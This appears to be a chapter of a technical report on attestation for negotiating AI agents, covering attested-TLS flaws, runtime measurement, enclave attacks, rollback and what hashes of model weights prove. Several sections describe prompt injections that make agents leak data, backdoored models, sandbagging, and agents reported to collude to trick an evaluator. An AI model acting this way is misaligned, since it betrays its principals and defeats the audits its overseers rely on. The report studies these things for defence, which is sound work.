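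Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* accepts the findings but objects to headlines saying that confidential computing's core trust mechanism is broken. Anjuna has an interest here because it sells confidential computing software, but it is right that the researchers broke a way of combining quotes with TLS, not the hardware or attestation in general.

### How the vendors responded

Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* accepts the researchers' conclusion and names three other affected systems: Meta's Private Processing, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, and a sample implementation from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. Privasys, another developer, acknowledged the problem in July 2026. The table shows the situation in mid-September 2026, according to Sardar and colleagues.

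| System | Response | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Security advisory in March, two more in August | Not among the systems still listed as vulnerable |
| The consortium's sample code | Declared vulnerable on 17 July | Archived on 22 July |
| Privasys | Seven advisories in September | Moved two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Advisory in July | Still vulnerable |
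| Meta's Private Processing | White paper describes quotes that cover the public key and the client's nonce | Still vulnerable |

Cocos AI's August advisories both scored 9.1, higher than the original flaw. According to one, the program checking AMD quotes could accept a quote whose data field was empty or missing. An attacker presumably wouldn't need a stolen key to exploit this, since the quote wouldn't have to match any particular key. The buyer's own checking code should therefore reject such quotes, and its developers should test that it does.

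### Repairs that cover the session

The repair that Sardar and colleagues recommend is to finish an ordinary TLS handshake first and attest immediately afterwards. By then, both ends can compute an *exporter*, a value derived from the session's secrets that nobody else can calculate. The buyer sends a nonce $n$, and the enclave puts

$$D = H(n, E)$$

in its quote, where $E$ is the exporter. If an attacker sits in the middle, there are two sessions with different secrets. The buyer computes $E_1$ from its session with the attacker, while the real enclave computes $E_2$ from the attacker's session with it. The quote contains $H(n, E_2)$, the buyer expects $H(n, E_1)$, and the check fails.

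This works only if the measured program always uses the exporter from its own session. If it put a value supplied by the caller into its quote, the attacker could supply $E_1$. The buyer's agent must also not send its budget until the check passes, because the connection can carry data before then.

TLSLatch, by Gu and colleagues, is a different repair that needs no changes to the application or its TLS software. A small program in the enclave monitors outgoing handshakes and attests a hash of the enclave's key share $g^y$. It attests only a share it has detected leaving through one of the machine's active connections, never one supplied by a caller. On the buyer's side, another program lets the first handshake message out, then holds everything else until the quote matches the share the buyer received. An attacker that substitutes $g^a$ fails the check, and one that forwards the genuine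 $g^y$ can't compute the secret.

Gu and colleagues tested TLSLatch on a server with a chip from the Chinese company Hygon. On small requests, it took 57% to 66% less time than a system that wraps the connection in a second, attested tunnel. These results don't show how it performs on Intel or AMD hardware. The security proof assumes that the enclave's operating system and TLS software keep $y$ secret. It also doesn't cover shortened handshakes that resume an earlier session, so an agent that reconnects often should turn off resumption. TLSLatch doesn't stop a connection from being diverted to a compromised machine that the buyer's policy accepts.

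Sardar and colleagues argue that stopping relays requires a shared secret in the quote, whereas TLSLatch uses only the public value $g^y$. The two positions are less opposed than they seem, because the public values differ. Sardar and colleagues tested a public signing key, and a thief with the matching private key can authenticate any key share. A key share belongs to one exchange, so stealing $y$ would expose that session and not later ones. TLSLatch's approach wasn't among the seven they tested, and a similar machine-checked analysis of it would be useful.

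The standards for attested TLS are unfinished. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has a working group on it called SEAT, and *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) reports that the group's charter requires formal analysis. An earlier IETF proposal was withdrawn by its writers on 23 July 2026. Its successor still attests during the handshake but adds the option of attesting again afterwards. Sardar and colleagues think that the later attestation may stop relays but makes the earlier one unnecessary. Their document is also a draft by individual contributors, not an IETF decision.

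### When two agents attest each other

The ProVerif study covered only connections in which the server alone attests, so it doesn't show that mutual attestation is safe. TLSLatch supports mutual attestation. The client's enclave first attests its key share, with a label that marks it as the client's. The server's enclave checks this attestation, then produces a quote that covers both key shares. The client releases its data only after checking that quote.

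Labels are especially important for the cooperative protocol between the buyer and the supplier, because both run the same program and so have the same measurement. Without labels, an attacker could send the buyer's nonce back to the buyer as if it were the supplier's challenge. The buyer's enclave would sign a quote over that nonce, and the attacker would return the quote as the supplier's. The buyer would find its own nonce and the expected measurement in the quote, conclude that the supplier was running the same program, and cooperate. The supplier could then collect the temptation payoff without having attested anything.

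Protecting the session also isn't enough for a trade, because an offer can outlast the connection that carried it. It may sit in a message queue or reach an arbitrator months later. It may also pass through a gateway that decrypts the connection and could alter the price. Each agent therefore needs a key for signing its offers, and its quote has to cover that key. The supplier's enclave could generate such a key, with public half $k_S$, and put

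$$D_S = H(\text{"supplier"},\ n_B,\ E,\ k_S)$$

in its quote, where $n_B$ is the buyer's nonce. The buyer's enclave would do the same with its own label, the supplier's nonce and its own key $k_B$. Each agent would accept only offers signed with the key in the other's quote. Each signed offer should also include the recipient's public key and a serial number, so that nobody can redirect it to another buyer or submit it twice.

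The offer key should expire after one trade, to limit what a thief can do with it. The code inside the enclave must also determine which offers get signed. With Intel's SGX, an unattested program outside the enclave calls the functions inside it, and Sasaki and colleagues point out that the quote can look the same when a tampered program makes the calls. If the supplier's enclave signs any price the outside program passes to it, the signature is genuine, but the agreed negotiating program may not have chosen the price.

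The attestation quote also does not show that the supplier's agent had authority to sell at that price. To show this, the supplier can sign a statement that names $k_S$ and sets limits, such as a maximum order value and an expiry date. The buyer's agent would check the statement against the supplier's ordinary company certificate before accepting an offer.

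## What changes after launch

A quote tied to the right connection still describes the program as the chip loaded it. The buyer cares about what the supplier's agent does during the negotiation, which may be hours or weeks later. By then the agent has read files, downloaded software and called outside services.

### One agent's day

Suppose the supplier launches its sales agent at 8:00 and the buyer's agent connects at 17:00. The launch measurement misses all of the following unless the measured code checks for it.

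| Time | What happens | What can change while the launch measurement stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | The host passes the machine its settings and a description of its hardware | A setting could make the machine load extra code |
| 8:05 | The agent downloads its pricing module by the label "latest" | Whoever controls the label can point it at another file |
| 8:10 | It loads its system prompt, the standing instructions for its language model | The supplier can reword the instructions |
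| 9:00 | It opens its memory of past deals, on a disk that the host keeps | The host may alter or replace the disk |
| 11:00 | It reads a document from a customer | The text may contain instructions aimed at the model |
| 13:00 | It asks another service how much stock is available | The service can return a false figure |
| 14:00 | It sends a question to a model that another company runs | That company can change the model |
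| 15:00 | It replaces one of its own files with an updated version | The new file may behave differently |
| 16:00 | It restarts from a saved copy of yesterday's state | The agent loses track of everything it did today |

Real systems have had several of these gaps. Trail of Bits audited Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp before its launch and found that the system loaded some settings after the chip had taken its measurement. An insider at Meta could have added a setting that loaded malicious code into the enclave, and the quote would have stayed valid. Meta now restricts the characters a setting can contain and rejects settings known to be dangerous. The audit found 28 problems, eight of them severe. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

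The download at 8:05 is easy to secure because the measured code can contain the module's hash and reject any other file. Lit Protocol warns that labels such as "latest" would otherwise let someone swap the file unnoticed. The same method works for a system prompt. According to NCC Group (2025), Cloudflare keeps a log for WhatsApp's message summaries that records hashes of both the model's prompts and the enclave images, so Meta can't swap a prompt without leaving a trace.

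The agent's memory needs encryption and a check that nobody has altered it, but implementations of these protections can fail. Trail of Bits disclosed disk encryption flaws in several confidential computing systems that let someone with access to the disk read and change the data.

Hashes can't show whether a customer's document, a stock figure or a hosted model's reply is acceptable. A hash is useful when somebody can decide in advance which file to accept, and nobody knows beforehand what a customer will write.

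### Registers that record later events

Intel's TDX has four *runtime registers*, which the enclave's firmware and software can add to while the machine runs but cannot reset. Each addition folds a new event into the old value:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H\big(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{event})\big)$$

Here $H$ is SHA-384, $\|$ joins two strings end to end, and the register starts as 48 zero bytes. The enclave keeps a readable log of the events and sends it with the quote. The buyer's agent starts from zero, applies the formula to each entry in turn, and compares the result with the register value the chip signed. If the supplier deletes the 8:05 download from the log, or moves it after the 11:00 document, the values differ.

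zkSecurity, which audited Phala's Dstack software in 2025, describes how a real system uses the registers. One covers the firmware, another the kernel and initial file system, and a third the kernel's start-up options, which include a hash of the main file system. The fourth is open to applications. Dstack records the application's identifier and a hash of its configuration there before it requests any secret keys, so a program can't obtain the keys first and log a false configuration afterwards. Phala adds that the checks must run outside the enclave, since a malicious program could simply report that it had passed its own.

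The configuration hash covers the names of the settings that the operator may supply, but the events that zkSecurity lists contain no hash of the values. A supplier that passed the agent's system prompt through such a setting could therefore presumably reword the prompt without changing any register. A buyer who cares about the prompt should require it to be in the hashed configuration, or require the program to log the prompt's hash.

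On AMD's chips, the equivalent record has to come from software. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents one such design, Omega, in which a small monitor provides a virtual security chip. The monitor is part of the measured initial state. It records the firmware and kernel as it loads them and checks them against expected values.

The log depends on the program that writes it, so an attacker who takes over the agent at 11:00 can stop the recording or add misleading entries. The attacker can't erase the morning's entries. Even a complete log doesn't show that an input was harmless. The buyer's agent would see only that the supplier's agent read a document with a certain hash. To judge whether the document was harmful, it would need the text, which the supplier's customer may not want to share, and would have to predict how a language model reacts to it. The log is more useful after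 a dispute, when an arbitrator can demand the document that matches the hash.

### Unchanged code that behaves differently

In a *prompt injection*, someone puts instructions for a language model into material it is only supposed to read. The attack works because the model receives its operator's instructions and the outside material as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. For example, the customer's document could contain a sentence telling the agent to put the latest buyer's budget in its next reply. If the model follows that instruction, the agreed program sends the budget to the customer, and every measurement is still correct.

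Trail of Bits tested the AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser and found four prompt injection techniques that could make it send out a user's private Gmail data. The injected text imitated security checks, system instructions and requests from the user. The attacks worked through what the assistant read, so measuring its code would have given the same result before and after an attack.

An operator who has given up the ability to edit an agent's prompt can still inject instructions through a web page he knows the agent will read. The counterparty can inject instructions too, since every message in a negotiation is an input to the other side's model. Publishing the agent's code for attestation may make this easier, because a dishonest buyer could run its own copy, try thousands of messages until one produces a large discount, and then send only that message.

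Attesting more of the code doesn't stop what the model reads after launch from changing the agent's behavior. Limits on what the agent can do, such as the Airlock's rule that the passport can go only to the consulate, are more promising because they apply no matter what the model has read. Other designs put a separate, attested guardrail program around the model.

### Interference after an honest quote

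In the three cases below, the agreed program started, so the host didn't have to forge a measurement. The platform then let the host interfere with the program.

A host can break into a guest through the small programs in the guest's hardware description tables, which are unmeasured. In *BadAML*, Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues (2025) used these programs to run their own code inside protected machines under both Linux and Windows. The attack doesn't depend on the processor or the operating system, since both AMD's and Intel's designs let the host supply the tables. The measurement was incomplete, because code from outside the measured image ran with the kernel's access to memory.

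The obvious fixes all have drawbacks. Takekoshi and colleagues note that removing the tables breaks compatibility, and blocking the channel the host uses to pass them removes flexibility that clouds rely on. Measuring the tables makes any change visible, but someone must then decide which tables from an untrusted host are safe. Meta, which owns its servers, chose a start-up program that checks signatures on the tables. A supplier renting from a cloud company may have no one to provide those signatures.

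Takekoshi and colleagues instead run the small programs in a sandbox that denies them access to encrypted memory. Legitimate programs only need unencrypted memory, which the machine uses to talk to devices. The sandbox stopped the attack and left normal functions working on 18 configurations from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Each memory access by these programs became 15% slower on Linux and 76% slower on Windows, but the accesses are few and mostly happen at startup. The buyer can verify this defence because the sandbox is part of the measured operating system.

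Adoption has been slow. The attack became public in 2024, but Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-29914* (2026) lists Edgeless Systems' Contrast as vulnerable in March 2026, with a severity of 8.4 out of 10, even though Contrast's design assumes a hostile host. Privasys' *ACPI* (2026) proposes a similar restriction for Linux.

A running program keeps its working data, including where to continue after each subroutine, in an area of memory called the stack, and the processor holds a pointer to the current position in it. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, January 2026) showed that a malicious hypervisor could shift this pointer inside a protected AMD virtual machine without reading its memory. The attack broke execution integrity, the property that a program carries out its own instructions correctly.

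Researchers used the flaw to recover a private signing key from one faulty signature, log in without the right password, gain administrator rights and run their own code in the kernel. For agents, the login result may be the most worrying, because even if the supplier's program correctly allows only an authorised person to change its price limits, the host could make that check succeed for anyone.

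AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the flaw 3.2 out of 10 and lists no loss of confidentiality. That rating is hard to reconcile with the recovery of a private key, even if the score counts only the flaw's direct effect. On machines without the patch, Zhang and colleagues recommend turning off hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a processor core.

**Live migration.** Cloud companies use live migration to move a running virtual machine to another server with only a brief pause. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) reviewed Intel's version for Google, with Intel's cooperation, in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*. They found that a malicious receiving host could switch the arriving machine into debug mode and read its memory, after the machine had passed attestation and received confidential data. The buyer's agent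 would have seen in the 17:00 attestation that debug mode was off, and the host could have turned it on at 17:05.

The flaw scored 7.9 out of 10, and the review found four less severe ones that leak memory from the TDX module. Version 1.5 of the module, which introduced migration and nested virtual machines, added almost 35,000 lines of code that everyone relying on TDX now has to trust. Intel has fixed the flaws, and Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited them against its customers. Only machines that allow migration were exposed. The quote shows whether a machine allows migration, so a buyer can refuse machines that do.

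In both the AMD and Intel cases, months passed between the discovery of the flaw and when a buyer could require the fix. Zhang and colleagues told AMD in March 2025, and AMD released the first patches in July. But AMD didn't update its bulletin with the minimum versions a verifier should look for in a quote until 27 February 2026. Intel delivered fixed modules between September and December 2025, and planned to wait until after disclosure in February to begin the process that lets verifiers require them. During those months, the buyer had no reason to reject an unpatched server.

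Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* warn that the further TDX flaws Intel disclosed in August could let a host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory on any Google Cloud TDX machine. They also report that Google has patched its servers, which reassures a buyer whose counterpart runs on them. For any other host, the buyer's agent has to check version numbers itself. Trail of Bits found that the WhatsApp client had taken AMD's patch level from the quote alone, where compromised firmware could falsify it. The client now reads the patch level from the certificate that AMD signs.

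### Rollback

A *rollback* gives a program an old but genuine version of its own data. Suppose the supplier's agent may spend $10,000 a day on materials and records its spending on an encrypted disk. The host copies the disk in the morning, waits until the agent has spent the $10,000, and restarts the agent with the morning's copy. The copy decrypts correctly because the key is the same, and the agent spends another $10,000. After $n$ such restarts, it could have spent $(n+1)$ times its limit.

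A rollback can also extract a secret. Suppose the buyer has disclosed a budget, a whole number of dollars below a million, to the supplier's enclave. The enclave's program answers one question per trade, telling the supplier only whether a proposed price is within the budget. If the enclave has saved the budget to disk, the supplier can restart it from the same copy before each question and halve the possible range each time. Since $2^{20}$ is just over a million, 20 restarts reveal the exact figure, even though the program never breaks its one-question limit.

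Checking a fresh quote doesn't detect that the host has restored an agent from an old saved state, because the restored agent runs the agreed code and answers the new nonce correctly. The program needs a record that the host can't roll back, such as a counter held by the counterpart or on a blockchain, and should refuse any saved state whose counter value is out of date. It can also keep the budget only in memory, so that a restart destroys it.

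That last measure assumes that the chip prevents rollback of memory, which AMD's chips have not always done. *CacheWarp* (Zhang, Gerlach and colleagues, 2024) showed that a host could undo a protected machine's recent writes to memory. AMD has since fixed this with an update for the affected generation and a change in the next. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) showed that a different flaw, in AMD's start-up process, let a host replay an old saved processor state and fake attestation.

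### Attesting again

The buyer can ask for a new quote before each important step. Jin and colleagues produce one for every user input. New quotes let the buyer detect a replaced program and apply new revocation lists and version requirements throughout a long negotiation. On AMD, though, later quotes repeat the launch measurement, so they don't show whether the agent replaced a file after launch. On TDX, they show the change only if the program logged it.

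Repeated quotes also don't reliably expose the platform attacks. A machine attacked with StackWarp still has the right measurement. Swidowski and colleagues note that in the migration attack, the host could abandon the move and use stolen credentials against the original machine, whose own debug flag would still be off.

Omega puts more into each report. According to *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, the user sends a nonce and a policy with each request, and Omega returns the result with measurements of the input, policy, result, model, data and agent's own policy. This closes much of the gap for prompts, stored data and locally run models. The user can verify which document the agent read, but not whether it contained a prompt injection.

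### Controlling updates

A buyer who gets repeated quotes still has to decide whether each new measurement is acceptable. In Dstack, a key service makes part of that decision by checking an application's quote against a registered hash before generating its keys. *Verifying TEE Applications* explains that a modified agent therefore can't decrypt the previous version's memory or sign with that version's offer key. This protection depends on the list of approved versions. zkSecurity points out that an application keeps its identifier when its configuration changes, so a buyer who recognises the supplier's agent by that identifier won't notice an update. The buyer should check the configuration hash on each deal, or find out who can approve a new one.

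Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* recommends that five to seven people from at least two organisations control the list, that two thirds of them approve each change, and that each approved change be public for 24 to 72 hours before it takes effect. These safeguards are optional. Without them, one administrator can approve a new version that takes effect immediately, which gives the supplier back most of the control that the enclave was supposed to remove.

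The delay gives a buyer time to read the new code or stop trading, but Phala also delays withdrawals of approval, even in an emergency. With a 48-hour delay, an agent that closes one deal a minute could close 2,880 more deals after its operators discover a serious flaw. Even once it takes effect, a withdrawal only stops the key service from issuing keys, so an enclave that already has them can presumably keep running until it restarts. A better policy might delay approvals but let withdrawals, like the use of a stop key, take effect at once.

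Apple relies on a public log instead of a vote. Unmitigated Risk describes how Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices, records every production build in the log, and how the devices connect only to servers whose measurements match an entry. Apple could still publish a bad build, but only where researchers can inspect it.

A minimal image limits what can change. If the enclave contains no remote login, package installer or unneeded services, an intruder has fewer ways in and the buyer's engineers have less to read. zkSecurity's audit found that Dstack's production image still included the QEMU guest agent, a helper that normally lets the host send commands into a virtual machine. Phala released a new version in response to the findings. A minimal image does not protect against prompt injection if it contains a language model that reads other people's text.

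### Evidence for agents

These measures have mostly been tested on agents in prototypes. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulation that compares the agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions before each run and blocks the run if any differs. The checks run in the same process as the agent and produce no signed report, and the simulation doesn't measure the host. The checks also don't cover agents in other organisations that later receive the request, where a buyer would need them most.

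*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes AEGIS, a system that attests whether an agent's observed actions fit the job it has been authorised to do. If the supplier's agent may only read stock levels and quote prices, emailing a stranger would break the rules, whether an injection, an update or a disturbed processor caused it. Quoting a price 2% too high would still be within the rules. AEGIS also looks for suspicious patterns across agents on the same computer cluster, which a check of one agent could miss.

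*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) still lists runtime attestation of agents' actions as an open gap. It calls for hardware-backed proof that an authorised person approved each action. It also describes adapting TDX and SEV to language models, which have large memory needs and random outputs, as a significant engineering challenge.

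## What a hash of model weights reveals

An enclave can log the file containing the agent's language model, and the buyer can use the file's hash to identify exactly which model it is negotiating with. Program equilibrium theory requires more than the model's identity, because it assumes that a player who has read the other's program knows how that program will behave.

### Ten lines and eight billion numbers

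Tennenholtz's program is a few lines long, and anyone who reads it can tell what it will do. The code that runs a language model is also fairly short, but it mostly combines the input with a very long list of numbers, the *weights*, which training has set. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, has eight billion of them. Reading them at one per second would take about 250 years, and no single weight would mean "defect if the buyer seems desperate", because a decision like that depends on many weights at once.

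Even ordinary code is hard to analyse when an opponent has written it. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, calls formal verification of such programs "hopeless in practice". He recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code before playing, and the top three finishers ignored the code and moved at random.

### What a matching hash establishes

Suppose an auditor tests a model and publishes the hash of its weights. The supplier's measured program hashes the weights as it loads them and puts the result in its quote. If the two hashes match, the supplier is running the weights the auditor tested. The match rules out a cheaper model, a version trained further, and a *quantised* version, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory.

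Identifying a model by its hash is useful because models differ greatly in how they play. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) gave 25 models identical games and prompts. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5% of the time. A company's name is a much weaker guide than a hash, since the cooperation rate fell 33-fold between generations of OpenAI's models and rose sevenfold between generations of Google's.

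The check is as strict as the exact-copy program, so an honest supplier could fail it just by saving the same weights in another file format. A match also doesn't mean the model is good to deal with, just as a matching measurement doesn't mean a program is honest.

### What can vary behind one hash

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues write in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) that an exact copy of an agent needs the same base model, quantisation, prompt and surrounding software. A hash of the weights covers only the first two. The surrounding software includes the tools the agent can call and any filters on the model's inputs and outputs. One supplier could run a filter that blocks confidential figures, and another could run the same weights without it.

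An agent's behavior also depends on chance. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If an agent cooperates 90% of the time in a given situation, the probability that it cooperates in ten such deals in a row is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

The text that the model has in front of it can matter even more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that extra information in the prompt can easily sway how models play economic games. *The Memory Curse* (2026) kept the weights fixed and varied only how many past rounds a model could see. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Llama-4-Scout cooperated almost every time at every history length. In another of the four games, the same model gave these results when it answered without reasoning first:

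| Past rounds shown | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 100% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 0% | 5.3% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 66.6% |

These figures follow no simple rule, and the last one is an average of runs that differed widely. A buyer who had tested this model with no history would have expected complete cooperation, but would have seen almost none after one round.

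The same weights can also give different answers on different machines, because computers round numbers, which makes the order of additions matter. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ gives 0, while $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ gives 1. A GPU splits long sums among many processing units, and the order can change with the chip, the software and the number of requests it handles together. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the rest of the reply can change too. Always choosing the most likely token removes the deliberate randomness but not these rounding differences.

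### Limits on deciding what a program will do

No checker can decide, for every program a supplier might write, whether it would ever reveal the buyer's budget. Suppose one could. Given any program $P$, someone could write a new program that runs $P$ without giving it the budget, and then reveals the budget. The new program reveals the budget only if $P$ finishes, so the checker's verdict would show whether $P$ ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide this for every program. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

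The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but the buyer may still be able to prove things about a particular one, as people do about FairBot. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to a language model on its own, because the model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token and accepts only a limited length of text. A checker could in principle try every input, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible messages of 1,000 tokens, far too many to try. The theorem does apply to an agent that writes and runs its own programs.

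### Backdoors that testing can't find

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and co-authors show how a dishonest trainer could use digital signatures to add one to any machine learning model. In outline, the altered model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature from the trainer. If it is, the model gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves like the original. Someone who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to detect the backdoor.

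Suppose the supplier trained its agent's model this way. The model negotiates honestly through every test, and the auditor publishes the hash of its weights. During the real deal, the supplier's stock service returns a figure with a signed string attached, and the model starts passing on the buyer's budget. The hash still matches because the weights never changed.

An inspector who has the weights might spot the signature check, but Goldwasser and co-authors describe a second backdoor that survives such an inspection. It works for models trained with *random features*, a method that passes the data through a fixed set of random numbers and trains only the step after that. The trainer uses the prescribed method and data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, even someone with the finished weights and all the training data can't detect the backdoor.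 A supplier who wanted to attest a model's training would therefore also need to prove where the random numbers came from.

Both results concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and the second covers models much simpler than a modern language model. They rule out a general test that could show any set of weights to be free of backdoors, but they aren't evidence that a particular model has one. Someone would have to plant a backdoor, and a supplier that uses another company's published model had no chance to do so during the original training. A hash of a widely used open model is therefore more reassuring than a hash of the supplier's own model.

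### Models that behave differently in tests

The auditor's tests are also less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) includes deliberate underperformance by models among the problems facing AI audits. It cites *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers prompted strong models to score badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping up their scores on general tests. They also trained models to hide an ability until the prompt contained a password, which is a simple backdoor.

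People told or trained those models to mislead the test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came closer to doing this without such instructions. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, cite reports that the agents worked together to trick the evaluator and that some ended their own runs to get information for the others. Agents that study how a test scores them could also behave well only while they think they are being tested, although the incident doesn't show that these agents did.

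Suppose that an auditor runs 500 trial negotiations and the supplier's agent never leaks a budget. If real deals resemble the trials, the auditor can be 95% confident that the agent leaks in fewer than about

$$\frac{3}{500} = 0.6\%$$

of them. If the agent can tell the two apart, the trials set no limit on what it does in real deals. Invented company names and suspiciously round numbers might be enough to give a trial away. Repeating a test may also weaken it, as Kundu and colleagues suggest when they warn that publicising misleading test conditions could make later evaluations less valid once models become familiar with them.

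### Tying a test result to a hash

Schnabl and colleagues designed a protocol that ties a test score to the exact weights that produced it, so the buyer doesn't need to take the supplier's word for the score.

1. If the model is too large for an enclave, the developer can have another enclave quantise it and attest that the smaller version came from the full one.
2. The developer sends encrypted weights to a fresh enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions. Neither can see the other's material, so the developer can't train the model on the questions.
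3. The enclave runs the test and publishes a quote that covers the result and the hashes of the weights, code and questions.
4. When a customer later uses the model, an enclave checks that the weights match the tested ones. It returns each reply with a quote that links the model, its score, the customer's prompt and the reply.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, quantised to 4 bits per weight, and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. On a test of general knowledge, the model scored 51.4% inside the enclave. The same quantised model scored 52.6% and 48.6% on two ordinary machines, and they attribute these small differences to random sampling. With 500 questions, chance alone can easily move a score by two points or more. A version with 16 bits per weight and a different context size scored 58.9% on a GPU. An attested score for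 a quantised model is therefore only approximate evidence about the full model, even though the protocol proves that the quantised model was made from the full one.

The enclave handled about two tokens a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on the GPU. Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of perhaps five times on GPUs with a confidential mode.

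A buyer would need a test of something other than general knowledge, which has little to do with keeping a budget secret. An auditor could write trial negotiations, run them with the supplier's system prompt, tools and sampling settings, and include the hashes of all of these in the quote. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes a similarly broad attested record for grant applications, which links the model and scoring rubric to the original submission, the cleaned-up text that the model read, and the output.

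Schnabl and colleagues start every session in a fresh enclave with empty memory, to keep one user's data from reaching another. A sales agent with three months of past deals in memory would still be in a different state from the one the auditor tested, and Llama-4-Scout's results suggest this could completely change its conduct.

### Running a copy and looking inside

If the supplier uses a published model and discloses its prompt, the buyer can also run a private copy and test it with the message intended for the real agent. This applies Oesterheld's simulation method to a language model. Cooper et al. point out that the programs in such games could be prompts that people write and models interpret. The buyer would need to run the copy many times, because a single run shows only one of the possible replies.

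With a private copy, the buyer can test the model on the deal at hand, which is better than a general score. But the copy receives only the buyer's inputs, so the test would miss a backdoor triggered by a signed string from the supplier's stock service. The supplier may also refuse to provide a copy, since a dishonest buyer could use it to search for a message that produces a large discount. The two firms could run the copy in an enclave that accepts a few questions and then deletes it, though this would also limit how much an honest buyer could learn.

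Another approach is interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model rather than only its replies. In principle, it could reveal a signature check or a plan to deceive that no test message had triggered. It requires access to the weights, but an auditor could use the protocol from *Attestable Audits* to run an interpretability tool on them, instead of a list of questions, without exposing them. No existing tool gives a guarantee comparable to a proof about a ten-line program. The second construction by Goldwasser and co-authors shows that, for at least one kind of model, full access to the weights isn't enough to detect a backdoor.

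### Language models that read each other's programs

If nobody can prove much about a model, models might still be able to judge one another's programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models can predict a program's behavior from its code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, classified 87.6% of the programs correctly, and 84.2% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that make random choices.

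The best model was therefore wrong about one program in eight. If one in eight of the programs it judged cooperative actually defected, the buyer could accept that error rate under the textbook payoffs, but not if a single betrayal could do lasting damage.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had two agents, both running the model Kimi K2, each write a Python program to play ten rounds of a game. Each agent could then read the other's program, see the results and write a new one, ten times in all. The researchers gave the agents one of three objectives: to maximise their payoff, to do so without deception or exploitation, or to do so and deceive where this helped.

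Agents with the cooperative objective mostly wrote defences against exploitation and sometimes copied their opponent's approach. Agents with the deceptive objective tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code that seemed designed to mislead a reader, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. The researchers also simulated a population in which successful types multiply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and collect coins, the plain payoff maximisers always won.

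Programs relied on reading the opponent's code mainly in the first of the ten exchanges. After that, the agents learned more from the results and adjusted their programs between exchanges.

In these games the Python program makes the moves without further input from the opaque model, so the counterpart can read exactly what it will face. Two trading agents could do the same for a simple deal by having their models write short programs and attesting the programs. This wouldn't suit a negotiation in which the agent has to interpret free-form messages.

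Glass's tournament uses no code. Each player is a short document in plain English that describes how to treat others. One player can split a sum of money equally or take it all, and a language model (Claude Opus 4.6) reads both players' documents and decides what that player's strategy requires. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) similarly uses language models as approximate interpreters of other players' programs.

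In a tournament of nine strategies, Mirror shares with any strategy that would share with it. Eight of the nine, including its own copy, shared with Mirror. Only the strategy that shares with everyone shared with the one that always takes. Conditional cooperators did best over a wide range of payoffs, as one would hope from program equilibrium theory. A reader that uses judgement also tolerates differences in wording that would defeat the exact-copy program, but it sometimes misclassifies a cooperative strategy.

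The tournament has two features that a market lacks. Glass banned secret handshakes, in which strategies recognise each other by a keyword. The model also carries out each document as written, so a player can't publish one strategy and follow another. For real agents, the document corresponds to the system prompt, which a hash of the weights doesn't cover.

### Models that are told they are alike

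Two agents that run the same weights might cooperate for a different reason. If the buyer's agent believes the supplier's agent will make the same choice, it may reason that cooperating leads to a payoff of 3 and defecting to a payoff of 1. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's.

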